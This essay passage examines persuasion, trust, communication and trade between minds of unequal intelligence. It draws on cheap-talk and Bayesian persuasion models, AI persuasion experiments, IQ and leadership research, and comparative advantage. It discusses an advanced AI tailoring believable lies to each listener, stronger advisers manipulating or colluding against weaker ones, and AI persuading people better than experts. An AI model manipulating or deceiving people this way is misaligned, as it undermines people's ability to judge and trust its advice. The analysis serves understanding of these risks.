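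Forecasts can't be proved in advance either, because present evidence never guarantees a future event. People can score a forecaster on past predictions, but a good record on questions about next month gives only weak support to a forecast about the next century. If the town asks whether it will still need the hospital in fifty years, it will have built the hospital long before it can check the answer.

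Goals are even harder to check. To prove that a machine will pursue its goal, someone must define the goal exactly, and people rarely manage this for the things they care about most. If the town defined the hospital's goal as the fewest possible deaths on its wards, a machine could provably achieve it by turning away everyone likely to die.

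## Persuasion and trust between unequal minds

If the town asks a stronger mind whether it should care about the average ambulance journey or the worst one, the townspeople must decide whether to believe advice they cannot check. The stronger mind may know a great deal about how they form their opinions, while they know very little about how it forms its own. A parent can usually guess which story will get a four-year-old to sleep, but the child is unlikely to guess that the parent chose a short one because guests are coming at eight.

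In a conversation, a stronger mind may lead a weaker one to a belief that the weaker mind takes for its own conclusion. A weaker chess player, by contrast, at least knows who the opponent is and what the opponent wants.

A more intelligent mind's advantage in persuasion has limits. A person is far more intelligent than a cat but still cannot talk it into a carrier, because cats do not respond to arguments. Predicting a weaker mind also takes some interest in it, and the metahumans in Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table" tend to overlook human concerns. It takes information about the weaker mind too, though a mind that had talked with millions of people would have plenty.

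### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing people means giving them relevant facts and letting them draw their own conclusions. Persuading them means trying to lead them to a particular conclusion with evidence or reasons they can weigh. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but one workable test is whether the method would fail if the listener understood how it worked.

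A doctor informs a patient when she tells him that 90 per cent of people survive an operation and 10 per cent die. She persuades him when she recommends the operation and explains why. If she mentions only the survival rate because she knows that patients agree more readily when they don't hear about deaths, she is manipulating him, even though what she says is true.

Parents constantly simplify what they tell children. Yampolskiy lists several answers to a child who asks where babies come from. The answer that a seed and an egg join together is simplified but informative, while the answer that a stork brings them is false. A parent can also manipulate a child with the truth, by giving an answer so technical that the child doesn't understand it but thinks the question has been answered. A manipulator may mean well, as many parents do and the machines in Banks's Culture novels often do.

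*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a harder case, a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car is wrong for them, which makes the others more willing to believe that it is right for them. This works even if the customers know why he does it, so by this test it is not manipulation. But the salesman's best strategy leaves the remaining customers only just willing to buy, so he keeps all the benefit of the sale and the persuasion does them no good.

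A weaker mind may be unable to apply the test, because it might not understand the stronger mind's method even after a full explanation.

### When interests differ

Communication can also fail between equally intelligent parties who understand each other perfectly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the listener needs to know, but who wants the listener to act slightly differently than the listener would choose to. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the listener cannot check whether it is true.

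Suppose a town must decide what percentage of its budget to spend on flood defences. Its adviser knows the right figure, but the town considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The town's loss is the square of the difference between what it spends and the right figure. The adviser always wants the town to spend ten percentage points more than the right figure, a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

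If the town believed exact figures, an adviser who knew that the right figure was 50 would say 60. The town would expect this and subtract ten, so the adviser would say 70, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Vague messages work better because the adviser can exaggerate only by a large jump. With this bias, the most informative messages possible are "below 30" and "above 30". The town then spends the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If the right figure is exactly 30, the adviser wants the town to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it does not mind which message it sends. If the right figure is lower, it prefers 15, and if it is higher, 65, so it has no reason to lie.

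A third message is impossible. For the adviser to be indifferent at each boundary, each range must be 40 points longer than the one below it, which is four times the bias. Even if the first range had almost no length, three ranges would need 120 points, and the scale has only 100. A bias of one point would allow seven messages, while with a bias of 25 points or more, the adviser could convey nothing.

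This calculation does not depend on intelligence. An adviser who knew the right figure to ten decimal places could still convey only "low" or "high". The two messages reduce the town's typical error from about 29 points to 18, but they leave out most of what the adviser knows.

People in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts, possibly because they dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this dislike to the model by lowering an adviser's payoff for lying. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as advisers, and all of them revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. They usually stated the right figure plus their own bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference. However,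 when the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allowed, the models designed for step-by-step reasoning named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. These models could be strategically vague but did not do so unprompted, and a listener could not count on a future system to reveal as much.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed how much an adviser can achieve without lying if it controls what evidence is gathered. In their example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses what investigation to carry out but must by law report the full result.

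Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with one that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three out of every seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
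| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first column are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60 per cent of all defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge is no worse off by her own standard, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. She is right about 70 defendants, 30 guilty and 40 innocent, and she would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone. Listeners who reason correctly and know how the speaker produced the evidence can't lose on average by hearing it, because they can always ignore it. The 30 innocent people she convicts are much worse off, but her standard counts their convictions only as mistakes.

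A prosecutor can win fewer convictions from a judge who worries more about convicting the innocent. Matthew Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. If the judge required 90 per cent certainty, for instance, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions per hundred defendants.

The judge loses her protection if she reasons badly. Suppose she forgets that 70 of every 100 defendants are innocent and starts each case at even odds. The prosecutor can then choose an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for nine in ten innocent ones. She convicts 93 of every 100 defendants, and only 37 of the 100 verdicts are correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms listeners, limited rationality may be the reason.

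An adviser can exploit other reasoning errors without necessarily hurting the listener. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers listeners who change their minds less than the evidence warrants. An adviser who wants them to form a high estimate can prove the truth to them once and then, if the true value is high, prove it again to raise their estimate further.

A weaker mind may make mistakes that a stronger mind can foresee, and it may not know how the stronger mind selected the evidence. The judge in the original example, by contrast, knows exactly how often the investigation points to guilt when the defendant is innocent, and she could not do her calculation without that number.

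### Words as a weapon

In Chiang's story "Understand" (1991), persuasion becomes so powerful that the listener's reasoning no longer matters. Leon Greco receives an experimental hormone to repair brain damage from a near-drowning, and his intelligence grows far beyond the human range. He easily evades the US government but meets Reynolds, another patient given the hormone. Greco cares mainly about beauty and self-knowledge, while Reynolds wants to save the world and regards Greco as an obstacle. Reynolds wins their fight by speaking a single word. The word brings together memories of seemingly harmless experiences that Reynolds had planted in Greco's mind, and Greco's mind dissolves as he grasps the pattern they form.

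The story assumes that a particular pattern can be fatal to a mind, as a particular input can crash some computer programs. Flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but no known sentence has a similar effect on people in general. Reynolds must also work out the pattern without testing it on Greco or a copy of him, whereas someone looking for a flaw in a program can usually run it thousands of times. Finally, Greco must be unable to stop himself from understanding the pattern, even though he knows his own mind better than any ordinary person knows theirs.

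If Chiang's assumptions hold, greater intelligence can make a mind more vulnerable. An ordinary person would presumably survive Reynolds's word, because an ordinary brain could not form the pattern. A more intelligent mind trying to influence ordinary people would have to use something they could understand, such as a list of facts.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people compared with skilled human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

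The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

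| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment. By the same method, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and an AI by 21.3 pence.

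The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

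There is less evidence that the AI understood its listeners better. The limits lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only 7. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But the researchers had instructed the AI to provide information, so they did not test how persuasive it could be if it exploited what it learned about each person. The advantage they observed is closer to the speed of Vinge's weak superhumanity than to Reynolds's insight into Greco.

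The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they suspected a persuader of lying was almost unrelated to the share of false claims the persuader made, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned something.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, face-to-face conversation, persuaders the listener already trusted, or high-stakes decisions. Experienced politicians and negotiators might do better than debaters. The chat system prevented people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have handicapped the human persuaders.

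### The argument against trusting a stronger mind

Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could use its knowledge of human behaviour to fit believable lies to each listener's abilities. This suggests a general argument that a weaker mind could never rationally trust a stronger one. A strong enough mind could find words to convince a weaker one of a claim whether or not the claim was true. The weaker mind would feel equally convinced either way, so its conviction would be no evidence for the claim.

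In the study of AI persuasion, 48 per cent of the participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. The AI failed to persuade about half of them, so the study does not show that anyone can be convinced of anything. A much stronger mind might fail less often, but even if it never failed, the conclusion would not follow, because the speaker might be honest.

Suppose the town thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that there is an 80 per cent chance its adviser is honest. An honest adviser would make the claim only if it were true, while a dishonest one would make it either way. When the town hears the claim, it should raise its estimate of the claim's probability from 50 to 83 per cent. If it put the chance of honesty at only 20 per cent, it should raise the estimate to 56 per cent. How convincing the adviser sounds makes no difference to either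 figure. On this argument, the weaker mind has a reason to disregard eloquence, but it can still trust a stronger mind if it has other evidence of honesty.

### Grounds for trust

A good track record is the most familiar evidence of an adviser's honesty. It is weak evidence if a dishonest adviser would have behaved the same way, perhaps to be believed later about something important. The record is more informative if it includes occasions when the adviser would have gained by lying and the listener later learned the truth.

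A continuing relationship can also give an adviser a reason to be honest. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a repeated version of Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the adviser tells the truth and the listener compromises in return. In the flood defence example, the town would spend somewhat more than it considers right. If the two sides would not later agree to abandon this arrangement, the listener gets the larger share of the gain from truthfulness. This gives the weaker party some bargaining power, but only while the adviser cares about being believed in future. A stronger mind that expected to need nothing more from the town would not have this reason to be honest.

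Rival advisers can help even if all of them are biased. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that several advisers can reveal everything they know if the question has more than one dimension. Suppose a town must decide how much to spend on a hospital and on flood defences. One adviser always wants more for the hospital but has no stake in the flood defences, and the reverse is true of the other. The town can ask each adviser about the project that adviser has no reason to lie about. As in a debate before a judge, this fails if the advisers cooperate with each other. Two stronger minds might do so because they have more in common with each other than with the town.

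An adviser can also commit in advance to a rule for what it reports. According to *On the Price of Transparency* (2023), a biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's setting would choose a rule of telling the exact truth, because vague messages make the town's spending erratic, which the adviser dislikes too. With a bias of ten points, the adviser's average loss is about four times as large when it can send only two messages as when the town can rely on exact figures. A stronger mind might therefore welcome an inspection system that made lying impossible, provided the weaker side could tell that the system worked.

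Sacrifices are another possible signal. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that an adviser who can visibly destroy some of its own money may be able to convey more than it could by talking. But the weaker mind has to know how much the loss matters to the adviser. Destroying a billion pounds would be convincing from a human adviser, but it might mean nothing to a mind that could earn the money back in an afternoon.

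A weaker mind can also refuse to discuss some matters. A bank customer who never reveals a password over the telephone does not have to judge whether the caller's story is true, but this rule also shuts out honest callers. The judge who forgets that most defendants are innocent would be right 70 times out of 100 if she refused all evidence and acquitted everyone. If she listened, she would be right every time if the prosecutor provided a perfect investigation, but only 37 times if he exploited her mistake. She should listen only if she thinks the chance of a perfect investigation is above about 52 per cent.

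The weaker mind has to adopt such a rule before the conversation starts and follow it even when given a convincing argument for an exception. This is hardest when the argument is sound, because the weaker mind must then reject advice it would have been right to take.

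## Differences in intelligence among humans

When people reject advice because they cannot understand it, the advice usually comes from other people. Differences in intelligence among humans are much smaller than those in most of the thought experiments, but psychologists have measured them for over a century. Some have asked whether a large enough difference prevents people from understanding one another.

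An IQ score shows how well a person did on a set of test questions compared with other people of the same age. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old scored 150. Modern testers rank people instead, setting the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. The scores put people in order but do not measure how far apart they are in intelligence, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. IQ tests also do not measure honesty, patience or kindness.

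### The 30-point claim

According to a popular claim, two people cannot really communicate if their IQs differ by more than 30 points. People usually credit it to the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who died in 1939. Discover Magazine's *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* says she never used the term "communication range" and suggests that Grady Towers coined it in his 1987 article "The Outsiders".

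Hollingworth (1942), in *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, wrote that a child who leads other children must be more intelligent than they are, but not by too much. In her view, if the gap exceeds about 30 IQ points, the others will generally not accept the child as leader, or will stop doing so.

The book is mainly about twelve children who scored at least 180, the only ones she found in 23 years of searching in and around New York. She had also tested thousands of other children, so she may have had good grounds for her opinion. But she supports the 30-point figure only with "observation of children", and she does not report how many groups she watched or how large the gaps in them were.

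She had also just described an exception, an eleven-year-old with an IQ close to 180 who ran for class president at a high school where his classmates were about sixteen. When a rival's supporter objected to a president in knee pants, the boy gestured at a portrait of George Washington and reminded everyone that Washington had worn them too. He won by a large majority.

Hollingworth used the older definition of IQ, mental age as a percentage of actual age, so her 30 points did not represent a fixed difference in ability. They equalled a little under two years of mental age at age six and more than three and a half years at age twelve. Adults do not keep improving at the tests every year, so there is no way to convert her figure into a gap between adults.

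Hollingworth's descriptions of children at play are better evidence that a gap can hinder understanding. A six-year-old with an IQ of 187 wanted to turn simple games into complicated ones with distant goals, and he used words his playmates did not know. When he tried to join children over twelve, who matched his mental age, they turned him away because they considered him a baby. Of six children with IQs above 180 whom Hollingworth knew when they were young, five had obvious difficulty in play. The sixth went to a private school where several pupils scored above 140.

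Hollingworth found that these problems eased as the children grew up, because adults can seek out people like themselves. She also attributed much of the trouble to having an adult's intelligence with a child's body and emotions. Her evidence is therefore a poor guide to relations between adults, whatever the difference in their intelligence.

### Simonton's model of influence

In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modelled how a leader's influence might depend on intelligence. Antonakis, House and Simonton describe the model in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). It starts with a group whose IQs follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16. If only problem-solving mattered, people would follow anyone more intelligent than themselves. A leader with an IQ of 116 would be more intelligent than 84 per cent of the group,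 and one with an IQ of 132 would be more intelligent than 98 per cent. Further gains in IQ would add less and less influence, but would never reduce it.

Simonton then assumed that people cannot follow someone more than about 16 points above them, so a leader who is far ahead loses the less intelligent members. He also assumed that members more intelligent than the leader will criticise the leader's ideas. A leader's influence is then the share of the group that is less intelligent but can still follow, minus the share that is more intelligent. The model gives these values:

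| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

In Simonton's model, a leader's influence on a group is 2Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1) − 1, where *x* is the number of standard deviations by which the leader's intelligence exceeds the group average and Φ(*x*) is the share of the group below the leader's level. Influence is greatest when *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which corresponds to an IQ of 119 in a group with an average of 100. A group with an average IQ of 110 would respond best to a leader with an IQ of about 129. Simonton expected the ideal gap to be smaller in groups that mainly want emotional support and larger in groups that mainly want a task done.

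The 16-point limit is an assumption, but the position of the peak hardly depends on it. With a limit of *k* standard deviations, the peak is at *k*/2 + (ln 2)/*k*. Doubling the limit to 32 points, close to Hollingworth's figure, would raise the peak by less than three IQ points. A study confirming Simonton's predicted peak would therefore provide little evidence about how large a gap people can understand each other across.

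Simonton also assumed that leaders do not simplify what they say, because less intelligent listeners might find this condescending and more intelligent ones might think the leader unsophisticated. If a leader could simplify without provoking either reaction, as Hollingworth's eleven-year-old seems to have done with a joke, the comprehension limit would no longer matter.

### A test on managers

Antonakis, House and Simonton tested the prediction on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About 2,900 subordinates, peers and superiors anonymously rated 379 managers, with seven or eight raters for each. The ratings covered leadership styles that people consider effective, such as inspiring others, setting strategy and helping people do their work, and some that people consider ineffective. Only 171 of the managers had IQ scores, which came from a 12-minute test and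 averaged about 111.

Antonakis and colleagues adjusted for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, and found that ratings for effective leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. This pattern appeared in eight of the ten effective styles, though the evidence for one of the eight was weak. They had predicted a peak at 124, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had also expected the most intelligent managers to score higher on ineffective styles, such as avoiding decisions, but found no sign of this. The British Psychological Society described these managers as struggling to use the effective styles.

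The evidence for the decline is thin because few managers had very high scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about a dozen of the 171 were above 128, where the decline became statistically clear. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak, so ratings that only levelled off might have appeared to decline.

Antonakis and colleagues did not test the subordinates, so their study did not measure the IQ gap between any leader and follower. They assumed that the subordinates' average IQ was 106, based on typical scores for office workers. A manager 30 points above that would have an IQ of 136, and the sample probably included only three or four such people. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 30-point claim. The researchers called it the first direct test of Simonton's model and asked for larger and more varied samples.

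They measured how people perceived the managers, not what the managers achieved. Scientific American reports that earlier research found that groups with more intelligent leaders perform better by objective measures. According to the University of Lausanne, Antonakis expects very intelligent leaders to have less difficulty in strategic roles, where people judge them mainly by results.

American presidents show a similar contrast. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, reports a correlation of 0.56 between experts' ratings of 39 presidents and a trait he calls Intellectual Brilliance, which includes curiosity, inventiveness and wide interests as well as intelligence. These ratings are perceptions too, but the experts know how each president's decisions turned out. Voters seem to have been less impressed, since the brightest presidents tended to win by the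 narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb concluded in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand" (quoted by Antonakis and colleagues).

### Stories of enhanced people

In Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie Gordon is lonely both when his intelligence is below average and when it is above. Before his operation he works in a bakery, where he thinks the men who play tricks on him are his friends. As his intelligence grows, he realises they were laughing at him, and his workmates sign a petition to have him dismissed. Later he outgrows Alice, his former teacher, whom he loves. He decides that with an IQ of 185 he is as far from her as he was with an IQ of 70.

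Charlie loses Alice and his workmates for different reasons. Alice wants to stay close to him but cannot follow his thoughts. The bakers turn against him after he begins to outdo them at work, while he can still talk to them easily. When he loses his intelligence and returns to the bakery, the same men defend him against a newcomer. Reactor describes the novel as a portrait of an unacknowledged caste system of intelligence, and points out that Charlie, after becoming more intelligent, looks down on others as they used to look down on him. Unlike the characters in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*, who become more intelligent together, he has nobody to share the change with.

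The hero of Stapledon's *Odd John* has little trouble talking to ordinary people. He makes a fortune from inventions and speaks freely to the narrator, whom he calls Fido. But he lacks the company of equals, so he searches the world for other superhumans and founds a colony with them on a Pacific island. Such a colony might do for its members what Hollingworth hoped special classes would do for gifted children. But the colonists bring about the deaths of the island's existing inhabitants to make room for themselves.

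Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* (1993) and its two sequels depict two different gaps in ability. In the first novel, genetic engineers create the Sleepless, who never need to sleep and are also unusually intelligent and healthy. Being awake 24 hours a day instead of 16 gives them 50% more time to study and work, and they become a rich and productive minority. The title comes from a question about what such people owe to those who have nothing to trade. Ordinary people have no trouble understanding the Sleepless, but many boycott their businesses and support laws against them. Many of the Sleepless withdraw to a guarded settlement called Sanctuary, and later to a space station.

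The Sleepless then design children whose minds work faster still. These children think in "strings", large branching structures of linked ideas, and they stammer because speech is too slow for their thoughts. Even their parents, who are far more intelligent than most people, cannot follow them. The children eventually use computers to display their strings to one another.

### Misunderstanding or resentment

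People may reject those who are much more intelligent out of resentment rather than a failure to understand them. The hostility towards the Sleepless illustrates this objection to the 30-point claim, and Hollingworth's own cases give it some support. She reports that the gifted children suffered from malicious and jealous people, including teachers who wanted to "take them down a peg". The older children who called the six-year-old a baby would presumably have understood his ideas, but they did not want someone so small in their game.

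Simonton's model includes both causes, since less intelligent members fail to understand the leader and more intelligent ones are potential rivals. Antonakis and colleagues add that a very intellectual leader may seem aloof or unlike the rest of the group, even if everyone understands what the leader wants. Their results cannot separate these explanations because they averaged the ratings of subordinates, peers and superiors for each manager. The most intelligent managers should get their worst ratings from subordinates if comprehension is the main problem, and from peers if rivalry is.

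An interpreter can help people who do not understand a leader, but can do little for people who understand her and resent her. A clear explanation might even worsen their resentment by leaving no doubt about who was right.

### Larger gaps

Yampolskiy cites Hollingworth's book in discussing explanation across a "communication range", and argues that the gap between a superintelligence and an adult human could not be bridged. He also suggests that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. On a modern test, however, an IQ of about 195 would rank someone first among the eight billion people alive. An IQ of 250 would correspond to about one person in 10<sup>23</sup>, so the number does not describe any definite ability. Neither the 30-point figure nor Simonton's 16 points can be extended to machines or aliens, because both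 are differences on a scale that ranks humans.

Communicating across a much larger gap in intelligence would probably be harder than the human evidence suggests. Someone with an IQ of 100 and someone with an IQ of 130 may share a native language, and both know what it is like to be hungry, tired or embarrassed. Either may be the better cook or judge of character. When one of them stops following a conversation, they have plenty of shared knowledge and experience to draw on. A more intelligent mind that had never had a body or a childhood would share much less with a human, even if it had learned the language.

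It is harder to predict whether people would resent such a mind. People tend to compare themselves with colleagues and neighbours, and do not usually resent a crane for being stronger than they are. But Kress's characters also resent the Sleepless for taking over trade and jobs, and people could resent a machine for the same reason.

The difference between seeming and being effective is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that the weaker party judge a leader partly by what it can understand. People might then reject good advice from a stronger mind, as Gibb thought they did with human leaders. In Simonton's model, a leader far above everyone in the group has no influence at all, because nobody can understand the leader. But the model covers only leaders who do not simplify their ideas and who need followers to accept them. A much stronger mind might explain itself simply,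 or pay people to do what it wanted, and neither would require anyone to understand its reasons.

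## Trade between stronger and weaker minds

A stronger mind would trade with people only if they had something it wanted and could not get more easily elsewhere. People who doubt that an advanced AI would trade with humans often remark that humans don't trade with ants, implying that humans are so much more capable that they can do any ant's work themselves and take anything an ant has.

### What ants could sell

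Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, replied that ants could do many useful things for humans in trade. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, drive pests off crops, or stay out of people's kitchens. Humans can get almost none of this by force, because they can only kill ants or take their crumbs.

Grace also estimated what the ants would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raised this to $5 because the ants might need more than bare subsistence to give up foraging. She assumed that a colony of meat ants strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person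 costs about $35 an hour.

At that rate, $5 pays for nearly nine minutes of a person's time, so hiring the ants would save little money in a small cafeteria. But Grace may have set their wages too high. Seventy grams a day would feed about 35,000 ants, not a million, and that many would cost about ten cents. She also chose a task at which ants have little advantage. They would have a larger one in cleaning the inside of a pipe, which would take a person far longer.

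Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and lasting identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply. Grace concedes that humans would be worse off than ants in one respect, because machines may eventually do everything that humans can, whereas ants can do many things that humans can't.

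A reader of the essay objected that ants have the bodies for these jobs but not the minds. An ant that gathers food cannot switch to looking for leaks when asked. People do use ants and bees, but mainly for things the insects do anyway, such as making honey. On this view, the failure to communicate is part of the capability gap, and something similar could happen between humans and a much stronger mind. Another reader answered that most of the jobs on Grace's list need only about a dog's level of understanding.

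### Animals that make deals

Some animals with modest intelligence exchange things with people. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, leads people to wild bees' nests. According to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, the honey-hunter subdues the bees and opens the nest with fire and tools, and the bird eats the beeswax left behind.

Honey-hunters in northern Mozambique attract honeyguides with a trill followed by a grunt. In 2016, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues compared this call with other sounds of similar loudness. The call raised the chance that a honeyguide would lead the way from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the chance of finding a nest from 17 to 54 per cent. Spottiswoode and Brian Wood later found that honeyguides in Mozambique and Tanzania respond more to the local call than to the other country's, which suggests that the birds learn it.

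Both sides keep signalling along the way. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 74 of 77 hunters who used honeyguides reported making sounds to keep the bird's attention, including words such as "show me the honey, I will harvest and save some for you". The bird presumably does not understand this as a promise, and it has no way to enforce one. Wood and colleagues reported in 2014 that Hadza hunters in Tanzania often hide or burn the wax so that the bird stays hungry and guides them again. In folklore, a cheated honeyguide takes revenge by leading people to a dangerous animal. *To Bees or Not to Bees* finds that the birds sometimes lead people to snakes and other animals, but probably not to punish them.

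Capuchin monkeys can learn to use a kind of money. In experiments published in 2006, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchins to exchange metal discs for food at prices the researchers set. The monkeys bought more of a food when its price fell. They could also be exploited. One seller showed them one piece of apple and added another half the time, while the other showed them two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys chose the first seller in 71 per cent of trials.

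Long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them for food. Jean-Baptiste Leca and colleagues reported in 2021 that adult macaques had learned to prefer objects that people value, such as phones, over objects such as hairpins, and held out for better food in return. One exchange included 17 minutes of bargaining. Although the macaques are much less intelligent than the tourists, they have bargaining power because they can destroy what they steal, for example by dropping a phone off a cliff. This is closer to ransom than to ordinary trade, since the tourist would have been better off never meeting the macaque.

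The reader's objection therefore seems right about ants, but simple deals require so little intelligence that a bird can make them, and humans are far above that level. These exchanges all end within minutes or hours, however, and none requires the animal to promise anything for next month. A stronger mind might likewise want guarantees that humans cannot give. For example, two machines that could inspect each other's programs might make deals that depended on the inspection, and people could not take part on the same terms.

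### Proofs and chairs

Even if machines could do everything better than people, the two could still gain from trade. The economist David Ricardo showed this for countries in 1817, and the same reasoning would apply to trade between the Zones in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. It depends on comparative advantage, which means being able to make something at a lower cost in other goods forgone. Suppose two minds make proofs and chairs:

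| | Stronger mind | Weaker mind |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in an hour | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chairs in an hour | 100 | 1 |
| Proofs forgone to make one chair | 10 | 1 |

The stronger mind is a thousand times faster at finding proofs but only a hundred times faster at making chairs, so the weaker mind has the comparative advantage in chairs. In an hour, the weaker mind can either find one proof or make one chair. If the price of a chair is five proofs, it can spend the hour making a chair and trade it for five proofs instead of finding one. The stronger mind finds those five proofs in 18 seconds, while making the chair would take it 36 seconds. Both gain at any price between one and ten proofs per chair. If the stronger mind were a thousand times faster at both tasks, neither could gain from trade.

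At five proofs a chair, a 40-hour week earns the weaker mind 200 proofs instead of the 40 it could produce itself, while the stronger mind saves 12 minutes over the whole week. Even if a chair traded for barely more than one proof, the stronger mind would save only about 32 seconds per chair. If ordering and inspecting a chair took longer than that, the stronger mind would make its own. A person can say about 80 words in 32 seconds, so clearing up a single misunderstanding about the chair could use up the whole gain.

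### Wages below the cost of living

In this example, the weaker mind can earn at most ten proofs an hour. If an hour's food and shelter cost it twelve, it will starve, even though trading is still better than not trading. Horses are the usual comparison. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull things, but for most jobs the work was no longer worth the hay. (Horses could not own property or vote, so their fate is not a forecast for people.)

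The example also assumes that the stronger mind has a fixed number of hours, but a machine might be able to copy itself. If another copy cost $1 an hour to run and made 100 chairs in that hour, each chair would cost a cent, apart from materials. Nobody would then pay the weaker mind more than a cent an hour. The economist Noah Smith has argued that this won't happen as long as computing power is scarce, because using it to make chairs would mean giving up something more valuable. He grants that people could be in trouble if they had to compete with AI for energy or land.

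A commenter under *AGI will not make labor worthless* takes this worry further, arguing that if AI systems could replace people completely and at lower cost, it would make more sense to use the resources that sustain people to run more AI. Another commenter replies that complete replacement is "a very big if". Professional chess players, for instance, still earn a living although computers play far better, because audiences like to watch people. But those audiences are human, so they can support players only while they have an income.

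A commenter under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thinks the theorem applies to narrow AI tools but not to machines that do whole jobs for less than any human could accept. The theorem leaves out both the cost of running such a machine and the cost of keeping a person alive, and the important question is how the two compare.

### Land, sunlight and theft

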